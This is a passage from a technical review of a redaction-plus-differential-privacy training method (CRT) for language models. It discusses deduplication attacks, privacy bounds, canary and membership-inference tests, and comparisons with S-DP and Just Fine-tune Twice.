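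Debenedetti and colleagues describe a similar attack on language models whose developers delete any long run of tokens that occurs in more than one document. Suppose an attacker knows every word of a medical form except the diagnosis. For each possible diagnosis, the attacker plants a set of strings that overlap with the form as it would read with that diagnosis. Deduplication cuts the overlapping parts out of the strings for the true diagnosis only. The attacker then checks which set the model has learned in its shortened form. Deduplication in CRT's experiments compared whole records, so this attack does not apply to them directly, but it would matter if someone removed repeated passages instead.

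Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, calculate how large the loss can be. They study a form of near-duplicate removal that acts only on clusters of similar records well separated from all other records. Replacing one record can then change whether other records are kept or removed, but it affects at most twice as many records as the largest cluster contains.

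If p is this maximum, epsilon grows by a factor of up to 1 + p for the Laplace mechanism, a simple DP method that adds noise to a computed answer. With clusters of at most five records, p is ten, so an epsilon of 1 can become as much as 11. This is no better than counting the changed records and applying the group bound. Hu and colleagues give no corresponding formula for near-duplicate removal followed by DP-SGD with randomly sampled batches, the combination CRT would use.

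Hu and colleagues expect the loss to be small in practice because near-duplicates usually make up less than a tenth of a text dataset. But the bound depends on the size of the largest cluster, and a customer-service archive could contain thousands of messages based on one template. They acknowledge that their bound becomes as weak as the group bound for a dataset like the one in the attack, where adding one record makes all the others disappear. They consider such datasets unrealistic and suggest a privacy-preserving test that blocks training on them.

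Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, because repeated text leaks far more without it. For CRT, removing only exact duplicates keeps most of that benefit, and the proof for a single secret still holds.

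## How the method did in tests and how later researchers judged it

Zhao and colleagues tested CRT on two small models. One was a one-layer LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes text one token at a time. The other was DistilGPT-2, a compressed six-layer version of GPT-2 pretrained on general web text. They compared CRT mainly with ordinary training, redaction alone, DP-SGD on the whole corpus and the S-DP training algorithm.

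The training text came from two sets of dialogues. MultiWOZ 2.2 contains written conversations in which people book hotels, trains and restaurants. CustomerSim contains customer-service chats that Shi and colleagues generated for the first S-DP paper, using templates and made-up personal details. Names, addresses, phone numbers and order numbers make up 18.3% of CustomerSim's tokens.

CustomerSim's text is built from templates, which makes it unusually easy to predict. In the first S-DP paper, an unprotected one-layer LSTM reached a perplexity of 3.06 on it, roughly equivalent to choosing among three equally likely tokens. At similar epsilons, DP-SGD raised the perplexity to 11.82 and S-DP raised it to 10.42. The difference between the two methods is not much larger than the variation between training runs, so S-DP was hardly a stronger baseline for CRT than DP-SGD on this dataset.

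Zhao and colleagues show their perplexity results in graphs and give no exact figures in the text. Their abstract says that models trained with CRT reach "almost the same perplexity", and a later summary describes the result as "the same or better perplexity than existing solutions".

### The canary test

A canary is an invented secret that researchers plant in the training text to see whether a model memorizes it. Zhao and colleagues used ten six-digit numbers and planted each one 20 times. After training, they ranked all million possible numbers by how probable the model found them in the canary's sentence. They then calculated the canary's exposure:

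exposure = log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(rank).

A canary ranked first has an exposure of 19.93, and an attacker could extract it by taking the model's top guess. A canary halfway down the list has an exposure of 1, and the last one has an exposure of 0. If the model has learned nothing about a canary, every rank is about equally likely and the average exposure is roughly 1.4.

Zhao, Li and Wang raised the main detector's miss rate from 0 to 0.5. Redaction alone and S-DP leaked more canaries as the detector missed more, while CRT's exposure stayed close to 0. Shi and colleagues had already seen the same weakness in S-DP. They deliberately made their detector miss the number 341752, and the number's exposure became high under both redaction and S-DP once the model had trained for long enough. At intermediate perplexities, S-DP leaked less than redaction.

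CRT's good result may come more from deduplication than from noise. If each of a canary's 20 copies was a separate record, deduplication left only one. In *Just Fine-tune Twice*, Shi and colleagues planted a canary only once and found an exposure below 3 in every model, including one trained without any protection. Removing the copies might therefore have been enough to produce CRT's result, though this is an inference. Zhao and colleagues do not state whether they deduplicated the text for the other methods. If they did not, the other models were trained on 20 copies of each missed canary, while CRT's model was trained on one.

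However, Shi and colleagues also ran CRT on text with one canary planted ten times, and the canary's exposure stayed low even when the detector missed it. They mention deduplication as future work, so their version of CRT probably lacked it. If so, the noise must have protected the canary.

Deduplication is part of CRT, so the protection in the original test is real even if deduplication produced it. But the test doesn't measure how well CRT protects a number that a customer repeats in 20 differently worded messages. Raising the main detector's miss rate also doesn't test the conservative detector.

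### The membership inference test

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to distinguish text that was in the training data from similar text that was not. Zhao and colleagues took 1,000 real secrets from the training text and invented 1,000 fake ones in the same format. The attack classifies a secret as real if its perplexity is low. Random guessing would be right half the time.

Zhao, Li and Wang judged the secrets in groups of 20, which probably made the attack much stronger. When Shi and colleagues attacked single customer names in CustomerSim, they were right only slightly more than 60% of the time, even with an unprotected model. They suspected this was because names such as Emily and Emilya were too alike. If every group contains only real or only invented secrets, and the scores vary independently, an attack that is right 60% of the time on single secrets would be right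 about 87% of the time on groups of 20.

Against CRT, the attack was right nearly 50% of the time, regardless of how many secrets the main detector missed. Against redaction alone and S-DP, the attack succeeded more often as the miss rate rose. If the groups don't overlap, 2,000 secrets make only 100 groups, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points. A 60% success rate on groups would correspond to only about 52% on single secrets, so this margin is less serious than it sounds.

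Shi and colleagues also tried membership inference in *Just Fine-tune Twice* but reached only about 60% against unprotected models. They count the CRT paper among earlier studies in which the attack failed. This test has therefore been of little use to later researchers, unlike the canary test.

### The comparison in *Just Fine-tune Twice*

The most detailed outside test of CRT comes from Shi and colleagues, who created S-DP. Their original algorithm worked only for recurrent networks such as LSTMs, so they designed Just Fine-tune Twice (JFT) to bring S-DP to transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and current language models.

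JFT takes a model already trained on general English and trains it further in two phases. In the first, a detector masks the sensitive words, and the model trains on the redacted text without noise. In the second, the model trains on the original text with DP-SGD. The model learns the style and subject matter of the new text in the first phase, which leaves less to learn in the noisy second phase. The second phase lets the model learn something from the masked words, which CRT never does.

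If the detector finds every secret, the first phase reveals nothing about the secrets, and JFT as a whole has the (ε, δ) guarantee of its DP-SGD phase. JFT can therefore use every record in ordinary training after masking the sensitive words, whereas CRT keeps every marked record out of it.

Shi and colleagues wrote their own version of CRT and gave it the same amount of noise as JFT, calculated for an epsilon of 3. They measured accuracy on several classification tasks, including MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and SST-2, where it judges whether a film review is positive. They also measured perplexity on ABCD, a set of customer-service conversations between real people. The table shows the results for a detector that masks people, organizations, dates and places.

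| Training method | MNLI accuracy (%) | SST-2 accuracy (%) | ABCD perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the full text | 87.60 | 94.80 | 4.96 |
| Redaction alone | 86.67 | 93.58 | 6.98 |
| JFT | 85.74 | 92.09 | 6.09 |
| CRT | 81.45 | 87.39 | 9.09 |
| DP-SGD on the full text | 82.10 | 86.12 | 8.31 |

CRT did worse than JFT in every comparison. It also did not clearly beat DP-SGD, although the main reason to use CRT is to avoid DP-SGD's drawbacks. On MNLI, masking reduced accuracy by less than one point compared with ordinary training, while CRT reduced it by about six, so noise probably explains most of CRT's loss on that task.

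Stricter detectors made CRT much worse. With one that also masks verbs, pronouns, subjects and objects, CRT's accuracy on MNLI fell to 74.61%, compared with 84.11% for JFT. On ABCD, CRT reached a perplexity of 13.11 and JFT 12.93, both only slightly better than the 13.60 of GPT-2 with no further training. Almost every sentence has a verb or a subject, so this detector must leave CRT's public set nearly empty, and CRT then amounts to DP-SGD on heavily masked text.

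### How much weight the comparison can bear

Small choices in a reimplementation can greatly change the results. Shi and colleagues found that ignoring masks when calculating the training error reduced one redacted model's perplexity from 64.82 to 37.90. They do not state whether their version of CRT also ignored masks. Adding a mask symbol and speaker labels to GPT-2's vocabulary raised the perplexity of DP-SGD on ABCD from 8.31 to 17.75. Since CRT also needs a mask symbol, 17.75 may be the fairer figure to compare with its 9.09.

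The DP-SGD accuracies for MNLI and SST-2 come from an earlier paper by other researchers, who tuned their models separately. Differences in tuning could easily explain why CRT scored 0.65 points lower than DP-SGD on MNLI. They are less likely to explain the gap of more than four points between CRT and JFT.

The results also depend on the choice of task. The test texts kept their names and dates, so a model had to predict the kinds of words that redaction removes from training. This is a reasonable test when the masked words are mostly harmless, as in an encyclopaedia. But nobody wants a model to predict Social Security numbers, so JFT's second phase is less useful when those are the secrets.

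S-DP and confidentiality are different guarantees, so equal noise does not mean equal protection either. The table's JFT results also depend on a detector that misses no secrets. With such a detector, redaction alone would protect the secrets perfectly, and redaction was more accurate than JFT on both MNLI and SST-2. CRT adds noise mainly to protect secrets the detector misses, so a comparison that assumes none are missed shows how much the noise reduces accuracy but leaves out its main benefit.

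### What happens when JFT's detector misses a secret

Shi and colleagues also tested this case. When their detector missed a canary planted ten times, the canary's exposure rose under ordinary JFT. Adding a small amount of noise to the first phase kept the exposure low.

This version is a better match for CRT, and it narrows the gap on MNLI. With a detector that masks all 18 types of named entity, JFT with light noise scored 82.76%, against 81.24% for CRT and 85.61% for JFT without the extra noise. On ABCD, it reached a perplexity of 5.78, still far better than CRT's 9.20 and also better than the 6.25 of JFT without the extra noise. Noise should not help a model predict text, so differences in tuning probably affected some of these figures.

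The amount of noise depends on an estimate of how many sensitive tokens the detector misses. Shi and colleagues drew ten small samples from the training data, measured the share of missed tokens and multiplied DP-SGD's sampling rate by that share, so a smaller share reduces the noise required. For SST-2, the samples were so small that the detector's recall could have been anywhere from 40% to 100%.

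The calculation also assumes that every batch contains the same number of missed tokens, which is not generally true. Shi and colleagues therefore call the resulting epsilon an empirical estimate, not a proven bound. The estimate is also weak for a person whose phone number the detector missed, because the record containing it enters batches at the normal rate, however rare missed tokens are in the corpus as a whole. CRT gives that phone number a proven (ε, δ) guarantee if its conservative detector flags the record.

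Shi and colleagues repeated the test with enough noise to protect the data even if the detector missed every sensitive token. JFT still scored 82.00% on MNLI and reached a perplexity of 6.64 on ABCD. Its two phases may therefore use noise more efficiently than CRT's division into public and private records, even for someone who distrusts the detector. But nobody has proved a guarantee matching CRT's for the lightly noised version of JFT.

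### Later use of the paper

Zhao and colleagues presented the work again in 2023 as a poster at the first Workshop on Generative AI and Law, held at the machine learning conference ICML. The workshop text includes the algorithm but no proofs or experimental results. In it, they recommend CRT for companies that want to adapt a general model to their own users' data, and describe the loss in model quality for transformers as "mild". The results in *Just Fine-tune Twice* suggest that this is optimistic, at least when many records contain something to mask.

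The 2023 survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* devotes a paragraph to CRT and reprints its attack results. It cites the paper mainly as evidence that S-DP leaves a high risk of memorization when the detector is imperfect, and calls CRT effective against membership inference. It wrongly describes redaction as moving sensitive data into a separate set, when CRT replaces the secrets with masks. It also mistakenly places CRT under the heading of fully differentially private models, although ordinary training on the public set gives those records no differential privacy guarantee.

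*Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (2023), another survey on closely related problems, lists 133 references but includes neither CRT nor S-DP.

Gusain and Leith (2025), in *Improving Privacy Benefits of Redaction*, do not cite the paper but also try to assign an epsilon to redacted text. They train a small network to choose words whose removal makes a sensitive collection of sentences look like a harmless one. Masking 20% to 30% of the words brought their estimated epsilon close to zero, while an earlier method needed to mask almost 80%. They acknowledge that such an estimate is not a theoretical guarantee, whereas CRT was designed to provide one.

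Discussion of CRT from 2025 or 2026 is hard to find, though a full count of citations might turn up more. Researchers are still working on the problem. Ganesh and colleagues proposed their own definition of a protected secret in 2025, and *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) has much the same aim as CRT.

### Private training today

Recent work on private training has tried to reduce the damage noise does to models while still protecting every record in full. Larger batches were an early success, because the same noise matters less when averaged over more examples. According to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models*, Anil and colleagues trained the language model BERT-Large with DP-SGD in 2021, using batches of two million examples, and reached 60% accuracy, compared with 70% for ordinary training.

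CRT benefits less from large batches than training with noise on the whole corpus does. Its private set is smaller than the corpus, so a batch of a given size includes each private record more often, which increases epsilon. To limit epsilon, CRT users must choose smaller batches, more noise or fewer training steps, which may offset part of the benefit of training on the public records without noise.

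Google trained VaultGemma from scratch with DP-SGD. Most organizations with private data instead fine-tune an existing model, training it further on a smaller set of their own text.

*DP-SelFT* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models fine-tuned with DP-SGD still perform substantially worse than those fine-tuned without privacy protection, even with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. The paper's method chooses which layers of the model to train. It first generates artificial text under a DP guarantee, then tests different sets of layers on that text while altering them in the most harmful way that DP noise of the same size could. Because the tests use only artificial text, they reveal nothing about the private records beyond what that text may already reveal.

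At an epsilon of 5, this raised the average accuracy of OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model, from 64.99% to 67.34% on four classification tasks. The improvement is modest, but Sha and colleagues need no detector, and their guarantee covers each whole training example.

Methods like this could also improve CRT by replacing standard DP-SGD for training on the private set. CRT's proof would still hold, because it requires only that this training satisfies DP.
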